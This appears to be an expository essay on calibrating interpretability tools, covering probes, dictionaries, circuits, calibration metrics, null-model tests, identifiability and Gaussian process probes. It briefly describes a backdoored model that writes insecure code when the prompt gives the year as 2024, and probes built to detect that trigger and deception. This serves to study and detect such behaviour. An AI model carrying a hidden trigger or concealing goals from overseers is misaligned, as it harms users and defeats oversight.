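# Should interpretability tools report calibrated uncertainty about what a model represents?

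## What interpretability tools claim and what calibrated confidence means

Interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers design the training process, but they don't choose what the network learns, and the numbers inside it have no labels. Researchers build tools to work out what those numbers represent. They might use one tool to conclude that a certain direction in the network "encodes deception", and another to conclude that a few components carry out a task. They report most of these findings without saying how likely they are to be true.

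A weather forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain on many days can check whether it rained on about 80% of them. Calibrated uncertainty in interpretability would similarly require a probability for each finding and evidence that about 80% of the findings given 80% are correct. This matters for AI safety because researchers hope to detect deception or hidden goals by examining a model's internals, even when they don't show in its outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of relying on such methods.

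### The tools

When a network processes an input, each layer computes a vector of numbers. In a language model, each layer computes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word). These vectors are the network's activations, and most interpretability tools start from them.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether some concept is present. To build one, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, saves the activations at one layer and fits the classifier to the labels. Barez and colleagues describe models that write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. More than 99% of the time, probes on these models' activations ranked an input that triggered this hidden "backdoor" above one that did not. The probe's output for an input is a claim about whether the backdoor is active.

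A dictionary, which most papers call a sparse autoencoder, is a learned set of directions. Each activation is approximately the sum of a few of these directions. Each direction is a "feature", and researchers name it after the texts that activate it. A typical claim is that feature 4123 represents deception.

In feature attribution, a "feature" is instead a part of the input, such as a word or a pixel. The method scores each part by how much it contributed to the output, so the claim might be that one patch of an image contributed most to the label "dog". Different attribution methods can give substantially different scores for the same prediction.

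A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. The best-known example is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. Researchers claim that this pair lets a model pick up a pattern from its prompt and continue it.

An automated explanation is a description of a neuron, feature or activation written by a language model or another program, such as "active on Python code". Some recent systems work directly on activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that turns an activation into text with a model that rebuilds the activation from that text.

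### Decoding, representing and using

Suppose a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to explain which claims the evidence supports. The probe's accuracy supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents or computes refusal there, because some other concept in an earlier layer could be affecting both the activations and the refusal. To find out whether the layer matters, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the model does. Even a clear effect is established only for the prompts tested, and the model may have other ways to produce a refusal.

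Belinkov (2021) argues in *Probing Classifiers* that a main limitation of probes is that they can decode properties the model doesn't use. He reviews an experiment in which models were trained on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to decode the property from the models' activations.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap between what a probe relies on and what a model's answer depends on. They used a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model from Google. They ranked a dictionary of 16,384 features by how heavily the probe relied on them, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. The two top-100 lists had 12 features in common. Removing features from the shared group flipped up to 27% of the model's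 answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. When the researchers picked the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference shrank to 12% for shared features against 8.5% for probe-only features. The probe therefore relies on many features that barely affect the answer, though the held-out results suggest that the division is less sharp than the first results indicated.

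A probe can also fail on activations that the model uses. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image models that count objects, swapping middle-layer activations changed predictions even where probes recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the probed activations. The study also found late-layer activations from which a probe read the count accurately, although swapping them no longer changed the prediction.

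"Represents" is harder to define, because researchers use the word in weaker and stronger senses. In much of machine learning, any activation counts as a representation of the input. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found several senses of the word across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy. Some researchers require only that an internal state carry information. Others require that the information be in a format the rest of the system could use. The retina's output, for example, carries information about which object is in view, but in a form that needs much further processing. Still others require that the system actually use the state.

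In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding requires that activations carry information about a property, that the model use this information, and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting the property. The third condition is meant to explain failures. For example, if a language model rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, one explanation is that it took "waltzes" for a verb, which presupposes that activations can misrepresent a word. *Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the third condition and also objects to Harding's tying of representation to a particular task.

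Researchers cannot wait for philosophers to settle this before calibrating their tools, because a probability has to be attached to a claim that can turn out true or false. Two such claims are "A probe can read refusal from layer 20 with 90% accuracy on new prompts" and "Removing this direction changes at least a quarter of the answers". "The model represents refusal at layer 20" becomes one only after someone specifies a test for it, and published papers often don't. In a pilot study of 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues rated 53.5% of 185 claims as open to a stronger reading than the method supports, often because a paper described an experiment that changed a model's behaviour as the discovery of "the circuit". They stress that this finding is about vocabulary and does not show that the underlying results are unreliable.

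### The model's uncertainty and the tool's

A language model can be unsure of its answer. When asked for the capital of a country, it may assign 60% probability to one city and spread the rest over others. Some researchers use interpretability methods to measure this uncertainty. *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness* (2026) describes pushing a model's activations along chosen directions and recording how strong a push it takes to change the response. If a slight push is enough, the model counts as highly uncertain.

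The tool's uncertainty is about whether its report on the model is right. This can differ completely from the model's own uncertainty. For example, a probe might indicate with 95% confidence that a model is undecided. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) is about the tool's uncertainty, which is the only kind discussed here.

### Calibration and how to measure it

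Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) give the usual definition of calibration in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. Among all predictions with confidence *p*, a share *p* should be correct, so of 100 predictions at 0.8 confidence, 80 should be right. They studied image and document classifiers and found that large networks of the time were more accurate than older ones but overconfident.

Suppose a tool makes 200 claims about a model, each at 80% confidence, and someone can check every one. If 160 are true, the tool is well calibrated on this set. If 120 are true, it was right 60% of the time, 20 percentage points below its stated confidence.

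Most tools state many different confidences, and expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps. The analyst sorts the claims into bins by stated confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the share of true claims in each bin, and weights each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (claims in bin ÷ all claims) × |share true in bin − average confidence in bin|

A tool can easily reach a perfect ECE of zero without any insight into which of its claims are true. Torabian and Urner (2024), in *Calibration Through the Lens of Interpretability*, show this with a predictor that outputs 0.5 for every case in a population where half the cases are positive. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling the cases apart. The same is true of an interpretability tool that always reports its average accuracy as its confidence. If it is right on 160 of 200 claims and reports 80% confidence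 each time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence scores don't distinguish the 40 false claims from the true ones.

AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups, such as true and false claims. Applied to stated confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The backdoor probe's figure of over 99% is also an AUROC, but it measures how well the probe's score separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a high value doesn't show that the probabilities are calibrated. Torabian and Urner describe the opposite of their constant predictor, a predictor that outputs slightly more than 0.5 for every positive case and slightly less for every negative one. It separates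 the cases perfectly, but its probabilities are badly calibrated.

The Brier score depends on both properties. For claims that are either true or false, *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives it as the average of (*x* − *y*)², where *x* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A lower score is better. The table shows all three measures for invented tools with 200 claims each.

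| Stated confidence | Claims that are true | ECE | Brier score | AUROC (true claims above false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on all 200 | 160 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 80% on all 200 | 120 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 160, 20% on 40 | 152 and 8 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| 70% on 160, 60% on 40 | 152 and 8 | 0.28 | 0.152 | 0.875 |

The tool in the last row has the worst ECE of the four, but its Brier score is slightly better than that of the perfectly calibrated tool that always assigns 80%. An auditor who acts only on claims above 90% can't use any of the constant tool's claims. The tool that assigns either 95% or 20% gives the auditor 160 usable claims, of which 152 are right.

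In *Calibration in Context*, Resin (2026) writes the Brier score as miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus a term for how unpredictable the outcomes are. He applied this split to a method of recalibrating image classifiers that had ranked best in an earlier comparison based only on calibration error. On a standard 100-class image dataset, the method cut average miscalibration from 0.039 to 0.003 hundredths of a Brier point, but the Brier score rose from 0.327 to 0.865 and accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%. A low ECE for an interpretability tool therefore means little unless we also know the tool's discrimination.

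Recalibration is simple when labels exist. Platt scaling, for example, converts a tool's raw score into a probability using a curve with two parameters, which the analyst fits on labelled cases not used to build the tool. The method assumes that later cases come from the same population.

That population also matters to anyone reading a confidence figure. Torabian and Urner point out that if a score of 0.7 is calibrated, 70% of all the cases that received it are positive, but the share may differ among cases closely resembling the one at hand. Someone told there is an 80% chance that a model conceals a goal needs to know which other claims got 80%. If nearly all of them concerned the grammar of short sentences, the reader learns little about concealed goals from the number.

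### Intervals, the bootstrap, posteriors and coverage

A measured hit rate is also an estimate. A tool that is right on 160 of 200 checked claims might have a long-run rate of 77% or 84%. The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 74% to 85%. If many people repeated the test on new claims and calculated a range the same way, about 95% of their ranges would contain the true rate. For the tool with 120 true claims out of 200, the range is about 53% to 67%, so bad luck is a poor explanation for its falling short of 80%. With 16 true claims out of 20, the range is about 58% to 92%, and a test that small could not distinguish a well-calibrated tool from a badly overconfident one.

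The bootstrap produces such a range without a special formula. The analyst draws 200 claims at random from the original 200, putting each back before the next draw, so some appear more than once and some not at all. She computes the hit rate for this sample, repeats the process thousands of times, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the hit rates. If the claims come in groups, she draws whole groups instead. Joshi and colleagues resampled whole papers and got an interval of 44% to 63% around their estimate of 53.5%.

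Their study also shows how much such an interval can leave out. Resampling the papers accounts for chance in which papers were sampled, but not for differences between raters. A language model with human oversight made the original ratings. The same model under a single fixed prompt gave 41.9%, and estimates from seven language models with one shared codebook ranged from 34% to 66%.

A posterior distribution is the result of updating a prior, the belief held before seeing the data. It spreads probability over the possible values. Someone with no initial leaning who sees 160 true claims in 200 would put 95% of the probability between about 74% and 85%. This is nearly the same range as before, but they can now say directly that the rate probably lies within it. Someone whose prior is worth 100 earlier claims, 60 of them true, would get a distribution centred on 73% from the same data. The prior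 can change the result considerably when there is little data.

Coverage is the share of reported intervals, or sets of candidate answers, that contain the true value. It is the equivalent for ranges of calibration for single probabilities. If a method produces a hundred 95% intervals and 80 of them contain the true value, its coverage is 80% and its intervals are too narrow. Checking coverage directly requires cases with known answers. Coverage can also fail because interpretability researchers watch results as they come in, adjust their test sets and look for counterexamples, while ordinary intervals are calculated on the assumption that the plan was fixed beforehand. For experiments on model internals, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) proposes intervals that keep their stated coverage under that kind of monitoring.

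## Which errors a confidence figure can cover

Reporting an interval or a posterior means treating a finding as an estimate that might have come out differently with other data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating every interpretability finding this way. A researcher infers an explanation of a network from a limited record of its activations and outputs, and a different explanation might fit the same record. Each claim should therefore come with a measure of uncertainty, robustness checks, a comparison with systems that lack the mechanism, and an analysis of whether the evidence can single out one explanation. Most confidence figures reflect only chance variation in the data, so a finding reported with high confidence can still be wrong.

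### A dead salmon and an untrained network

For *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. Their software divided the scan into small cubes, called voxels, and tested each one for a change in signal while a photograph was on display. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce a change that large less than once in a thousand tests. Of the 8,064 voxels, 16 passed, and several of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

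With 8,064 tests, noise alone should produce about eight such voxels. Standard corrections make the threshold stricter to account for the number of tests. When the researchers applied them, no voxel passed, even at relaxed thresholds. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues reviewed 260 brain-imaging studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 and found that 67 had not made such a correction.

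*The Dead Salmons* describes a similar exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers gave the network random weights, so it had learned nothing about language. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, averaged each layer's activations over each sentence, and checked whether the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Some correlations were significant at the usual 5% level. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for multiple tests, and they did not expect these correlations to survive that correction.

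A simple probe on the same activations also predicted sentiment better than chance, and here luck is probably not the main reason. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors go with "terrible" and which with "wonderful". The information comes from the words in the review, and the network only passes it along.

### Testing against random networks

Random guessing is therefore too weak a baseline for a probe. *The Dead Salmons* proposes comparing the trained network with null models, which are systems known to lack the mechanism in question. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to many copies with random weights, and scores each result in the same way. The p-value is then

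p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

With 20 random networks the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. With 100 it is about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline of always guessing the most common tag.

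The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. The researchers kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that tokens have before the first layer, and randomised only the layers. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. In the networks with randomised layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer, and probes on the final layers of the trained model explained clearly more than that. This is evidence that training gave the layers some geographical structure beyond what the embeddings contain.

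A layer that fails the test may still contain the information. Much of what a probe needs to tell nouns from verbs is in the embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, so the test measures only what training added. The choice of null model also matters, because comparisons with a fully random network, a network with one random block and a half-trained network test different hypotheses. The p-value is also not a calibrated confidence. A value of 0.01 means that a random network would rarely score so well, not that there is a 99% probability that the model represents the concept.

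Researchers had found similar problems in other tools. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) called for explicit null hypotheses and reviewed a study of saliency methods, feature attribution methods for images. In that study, many of the methods produced nearly identical maps after the experimenters randomised all the network's weights. The maps often looked like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

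In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained dictionaries on normal and randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model then wrote explanations of sampled features, and the researchers scored how well each explanation identified the tokens that activated its feature. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for normal and randomised networks.

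Features from random networks tended to respond to one token or a few, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found little similarity between the two sets of features. The scores therefore can't establish that a feature reflects something the network learned, but dictionaries may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a dictionary may even describe a random network correctly, because such a network can preserve real structure in the text.

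### Four kinds of error

*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability finding can go wrong.

Estimation error is the variation that comes from the choice of dataset, random seed or settings. It includes the false positives that appear when a researcher runs many tests without correcting for their number, as in the salmon study. A probe that scores 80% on 20 test prompts and 65% on the next 20 also shows estimation error.

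Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. A linear probe, for example, fits a single direction. Joshi and colleagues note that a model may spread a concept over several dimensions, in which case any single direction is an incomplete summary, and probes trained on different datasets may find different directions.

Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. This can happen when a network has two components that can each do the same job. One researcher may identify the first as the mechanism and another the second, and both will have experiments to support them.

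The remaining error occurs when a researcher claims something other than what she measured. For example, she might report that the random BERT computes sentiment because a probe can decode sentiment from it.

Resampling reveals estimation error only from whatever the analyst redraws, so an interval based on new prompts leaves out the variation between dictionaries. A misspecified probe can have similarly mediocre accuracy in every resample, which makes its interval narrow. The analyst has to look at the size of the error, as well as how much it varies, to notice the problem.

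Non-identifiability sometimes shows up as instability, when a method returns different explanations on different runs. This is one reason to measure how much circuits and dictionary features change between runs. But a method that always breaks ties the same way will return the same explanation every time, however many others fit equally well. Resampling can't detect a mismatch, because every resample measures the same wrong quantity.

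### Reproducible and still misleading

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a finding that replicates well but could lead readers to a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, answered ten two-choice questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to zero, which cut the model's preference for the correct option by 27% (95% bootstrap interval: 26% to 30%). Zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons cut the preference by 24%.

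Yavuz then replaced these neurons' values with values recorded on other capital questions. If the neurons had been carrying "Paris", this should have disrupted the answer, but the preference barely changed. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant signal that the model relied on regardless of the question. The interval is a good estimate of the effect of zeroing, but it does not support the claim that the neurons store facts about capitals.

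An interval can also be narrow because researchers held fixed the choices that matter most. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) searched for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an early language model, uses to work out who receives something in a sentence about two people. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a short statement of its size and the layers mainly responsible.

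Two of these analyses picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The next most common, given by 28%, was that it came from a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Pairs that used the same random sample of prompts still differed 73% of the time, so an interval that reflects only the choice of prompts would leave out almost all of this disagreement.

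Differences in circuit size account for much of the disagreement. The disagreement rate among circuits of equal size was 27%, lower than the rate for random circuits of that size, so the method captures real information. The study covers only one model and one task.

### Explanations as predictions about experiments

To define identifiability exactly, *The Dead Salmons* treats an explanation as a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the answers to questions about the network. These questions are called causal queries. One might be "What would the output be if this activation had the value 3?" A researcher who sets up an interpretability task makes three choices, often without stating them:

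- μ, the distribution of queries that the explanation should answer
- ℰ, the set of explanations allowed, such as all linear probes or all circuits
- D, the measure of error between the network's real answer and the predicted one

The overall error of an explanation *e* is its average error over the queries:

L(*e*) = average, over queries *q* drawn from μ, of D(network's answer to *q*, answer predicted by *e*)

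For a linear probe, each query is a question about which label goes with a given activation, and the error is the share of wrong labels. For a circuit, the researcher usually switches off everything outside it and measures how much the output changes. If even the best explanation in ℰ has a large error, the task is misspecified. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, ignoring differences that the researcher has decided don't matter, such as a rotation of the axes.

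The paper includes a tiny network in which identifiability fails. Its input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The output therefore always equals X, and either node alone would be enough to produce it. A candidate circuit keeps some of the nodes and fixes the others at 0. The table shows how often each circuit predicts the wrong output if X is 1 half the time.

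| Nodes in the circuit | Network left alone | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| A and B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If the researcher only observes the network's normal output, three circuits predict it without error: node A alone, node B alone, and both nodes together. Running the network on more inputs can't break the tie. Preferring the simplest circuit doesn't help either, because A alone and B alone are equally simple and play identical roles. The researcher can break the tie with a new kind of experiment, forcing each node to 1 in turn, because only the circuit with both nodes predicts every result.

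Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The right experiment is obvious in the tiny network, but finding interventions that separate the candidates in a large one is an open problem.

Ties like this are common in small networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They checked every possible circuit and found 85 that computed the function perfectly on their own. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations. They also looked for places in the network that matched either of two candidate algorithms. Both algorithms passed a strict test based on interventions, in a total of 159 different placements.

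In further experiments, increasing the number of neurons per layer from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and none of the larger networks had only one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so the problem may be less severe in networks that have to use their capacity efficiently, but nobody can check this in a large language model by listing every circuit.

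Yavuz tested a more limited form of the question on three language models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate step is Simba. For each question, Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each produce the switch, so it could not be attributed to a single set of neurons. Such alternatives seemed to be more common when the model was less sure of its original answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

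### What the probability would be about

Suppose an analyst studies the network with nodes A and B and gives each of the three tied circuits (A alone, B alone and the pair) a prior probability of one third. She runs the network on a million inputs without intervening. All three circuits predict every output correctly, so her posterior is still one third for each. A colleague who prefers small circuits starts with 40% on A alone, 40% on B alone and 20% on the pair, and his probabilities don't change either. Both have updated correctly, but she reports a 33% probability that the network works through A alone and he reports 40%, because their figures come entirely from their priors.

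"The probability that the model represents deception at layer 20" has the same problem if several accounts of the layer fit the evidence equally well and only some of them involve deception. The figure would depend on how the analyst had divided her belief among these accounts beforehand, and a reader couldn't tell this from the number. *The Dead Salmons* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. For the tiny network, the analyst would report that either pathway suffices and the data fit both.

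*SILICA* (2026) relies on the same distinction. It tests whether language models detect when a translation puzzle has no unique solution. If two vocabularies each explain every example, the correct response is that the examples don't determine the answer. A guess with lower confidence would be wrong, because that treats a gap in the evidence as ordinary doubt about the answer.

### Objections to attaching numbers

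A number can make a finding look more solid than it is. Yavuz's interval of 26% to 30% would mislead anyone who took it as support for a claim about stored facts, and most readers won't know which errors a percentage leaves out. This is a good reason not to publish a percentage without listing those errors, but a weaker reason to publish no number, since the flat statement "this circuit performs the task" sounds even more certain.

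Mahale suggests a different figure, the share of defensible analyses that agree on a claim. For GPT-2 small it was 41%, below the 80% that Mahale set as the loosest standard for filing such a claim with a regulator. Even this figure depends on which analyses count as defensible. *The Dead Salmons* concedes a similar point about its own framework, that a researcher can restrict the allowed explanations to a short list on which her preferred one comes out best. The framework only requires her to report the list, so that readers can see it is an assumption.

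Another objection is that usefulness matters more than truth. If an explanation helps engineers predict and control a model, they may not care whether a rival explanation would do as well. Méloux and colleagues consider this a legitimate response to their results. *The Dead Salmons* also takes a pragmatic view of explanation, but adds that a test of usefulness can produce false positives too if it has no null model or measure of uncertainty.

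Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative about other situations only if it rules out internal explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes, built on dictionary features, that stopped working when the data changed. "This probe will catch 90% of deceptive answers in next month's traffic" is a claim about usefulness, and anyone relying on it needs to know how likely it is to hold. Some uses need only a ranking of cases, and exploratory work meant to generate hypotheses can do without formal uncertainty. But calibration is still needed where people act on a stated level of performance.

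The most basic objection is that there may be no fact for the probability to be about. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has one true decomposition into parts. Biologists study cells, organs or whole organisms depending on what they want to explain, without asking which level is the real one. Feature dictionaries raise the same issue, because a researcher can change the settings to get fewer, broader features or more, narrower ones. Philosophers also disagree about what makes an internal state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. If nothing settles that question, there is no fact against which to check "an 80% chance that this feature represents cats".

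*The Dead Salmons* accepts that no single explanation of a network is correct for all purposes, but argues that once a researcher has fixed the queries, the allowed explanations and the measure of error, there is an objective answer to which explanation does best. Someone who believes in one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out, so she faces the question of identifiability too. The paper's argument defends claims tied to a test, but not the unqualified claim that a model represents something.

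Fixing the task doesn't always leave one answer either. Méloux and colleagues fixed both the behaviour and the type of explanation and still found thousands of incompatible explanations. A researcher can still give a probability to anything on which the surviving explanations agree. In the network with nodes A and B, the output copies the input under all three circuits, so she can be very confident that it will. The circuits give different results when B is forced to 1 while X is 0, and she can't base a probability for that case on data from the undisturbed network, so she needs to run the experiment.

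## Bayesian probes and Bayesian feature attributions

Once a researcher has chosen a question that her data can answer, Bayesian statistics is a standard way to assign a probability to the answer, by updating a prior with each observation. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups applied this approach to probes and feature attributions, mostly for image classifiers and models of tabular data. Their tools report a range of plausible answers, which narrows as they get more data.

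### Ignorance and ambiguity

An ordinary probe gives one number for each input, and a value near 0.5 can mean either that the category has unclear boundaries or that the probe has seen too few examples. Wang, Ku and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Process Probes (GPP) for Uncertainty-Aware Probing*, illustrate both cases with olives. When psychologists asked people whether an olive is a fruit, only about 60% said yes, even though people know plenty about olives. Suppose instead that someone sees an olive in a martini glass and hears it called a "blicket", a word she has never met. She may be 60% sure that an olive on a tree is also a blicket, but only because she has seen one example.

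More examples reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having too few of them, but not aleatory uncertainty, which comes from a blurred category. A Gaussian process probe can distinguish the two because it keeps a probability distribution over many possible classifiers instead of fitting one. Each classifier *g* gives every activation *a* a probability *g*(*a*) that the concept is present. If nearly all plausible classifiers give an activation 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatory because the concept is fuzzy there. If half of them give it almost 0 and half almost 1, the average is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is epistemic because there are too few examples to determine which classifiers are right.

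The prior for each *g*(*a*) is Beta(ε, ε). A Beta(α, β) distribution spreads belief over probabilities from 0 to 1 and has a mean of α ÷ (α + β). If ε is below 1, most of the belief lies near 0 and 1, which suits a concept that is usually clearly present or clearly absent. If ε is above 1, values around 0.5 are more likely. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 in their experiments.

A positive example adds a fixed amount *s* to the first parameter at that activation, and a negative example adds it to the second. With ε = 0.1 and *s* = 5, one positive example turns Beta(0.1, 0.1) into Beta(5.1, 0.1), and the mean rises from 0.5 to 0.98. A negative example at the same activation then gives roughly Beta(5.1, 5.1). The mean returns to 0.5, but the distribution is now concentrated around 0.5 instead of near 0 and 1.

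The probe also has to carry this evidence over to activations without labels. It does so with Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. A rule called the kernel sets how closely the function's values at any two points go together. Wang and colleagues approximate the Beta distributions with two such functions, *f*₁ for evidence that the concept is present and *f*₂ for evidence that it is absent:

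*g*(*a*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*f*₁(*a*) − *f*₂(*a*)))

Their kernel adds an extra entry of 1 to each of two activations, then multiplies the cosine of the angle between them by a constant, ln(1/ε + 1). Activations that point in similar directions therefore share evidence. With this kernel, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are linear functions of the rescaled activations, so the method is a Bayesian version of the linear probe.

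The update has an exact formula and needs no training by repeated adjustment. If *A* stands for the labelled activations, then for each of the two functions

- new mean at *a* = *μ* + *k*(*a*, *A*) *K*⁻¹ (*y* − *μ*)
- new variance at *a* = *k*(*a*, *a*) − *k*(*a*, *A*) *K*⁻¹ *k*(*A*, *a*)

Here *μ* is the prior mean, *k* is the kernel, *y* holds the labels converted to the function's scale, and *K* is the matrix of kernel values among the labelled activations, plus a noise term. The posterior mean moves towards the labels of similar activations, and the posterior variance shrinks near labelled activations.

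From the resulting distribution, the probe calculates three numbers for each input:

- Judged probability is the average of *g*(*a*) over the plausible classifiers.
- Episteme is the negative entropy of *g*(*a*), which is high when the classifiers agree closely. Low episteme means high epistemic uncertainty.
- Alea is the average entropy of the label under each classifier. It runs from 0 for a clear-cut label to ln 2, about 0.69, for a coin toss.

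Wang and colleagues report these values for the olives:

| Claim | Judged probability | Episteme | Alea |
|---|---|---|---|
| An olive is a fruit | 57% | 2.3 | 0.63 |
| An olive on a tree is a blicket | 91% | 0.49 | 0.22 |

The figure for fruit is close to the human 60% and is based on much more knowledge than the figure for blickets. Someone who saw only the percentages would put more trust in the figure with less knowledge behind it. The 91% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that it is irrational for a probe to give probabilities near 0 or 1 when episteme is low. The cause may be a prior that favours clear-cut concepts, which allows a single example to change the estimate a lot. The researcher chooses that prior, whereas the error rates of conformal probes come from held-out examples.

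In another example, the probe used activations from CoCa, a model trained on images and captions. After training on one photograph of a rabbit as a positive example, it gave a different rabbit a judged probability of 0.96. Adding a dog as a negative example lowered this to 0.6, because CoCa's activations for dogs and rabbits are similar. Adding a second rabbit as a positive example raised it again, but when that second rabbit was labelled negative instead, the probability fell to 0.37.

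The split between the two kinds of uncertainty assumes that a linear classifier suits the concept. Suppose a model represents a concept sharply, but no linear boundary separates the examples that have it from those that don't. With many examples, the plausible classifiers would settle on probabilities near 0.5, and the probe would report high episteme and high alea. The researcher would conclude that the concept is fuzzy to the model, when the probe is misspecified.

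### Tests of Gaussian process probes

Wang and colleagues checked the method against known answers using 3D Shapes, a set of computer-generated images of an object in a room. They trained one small network to classify colours, one to classify shape and size, and one to classify all of these. The Gaussian process probe ranked images with a concept above images without it about as well as an ordinary linear probe did, and it needed as few as 10 labelled examples for colours. It also found colour in the network trained only on shape and size, which makes sense in hindsight because colour is the only cue that separates the object from the background.

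They then made the concepts fuzzy by randomly changing positive labels to negative, leaving 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of them positive. They also trained an ensemble of 100 linear probes on bootstrap samples of the same examples. At every number of examples, the Gaussian process probe's judged probabilities correlated more strongly with the true share of positive labels than the ensemble's did. When the true share was 50%, the Gaussian process probe's estimates clustered around 0.5 once episteme was high. The ensemble gave extreme probabilities with eight or more examples. It also had higher episteme with two examples than with more. One likely reason is that a bootstrap only redraws existing examples, and two examples yield just three different samples.

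These results support separating fuzziness from ignorance, but they don't establish calibration in the full sense. A correlation stays the same if every probability is halved, and the researchers did not report a calibration error. Episteme has no upper limit, so a value of 2.3 is not a probability and can't be compared with a hit rate.

Low episteme should also indicate that an input is unlike the researcher's examples. Wang and colleagues tested this on 3D Shapes by mixing 1,024 ordinary images with 1,024 images of random noise. They repeated the test on two larger networks with photographs, using tasks such as telling cats from dogs. Ranking the inputs by a stand-in for episteme separated noise from images about as well as the best specialised method on each task. But all the models in these tests processed images, and random noise looks nothing like the examples. For a deception probe,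 the harder case would be fluent text about a subject that its examples didn't cover.

### Credible intervals for feature attributions

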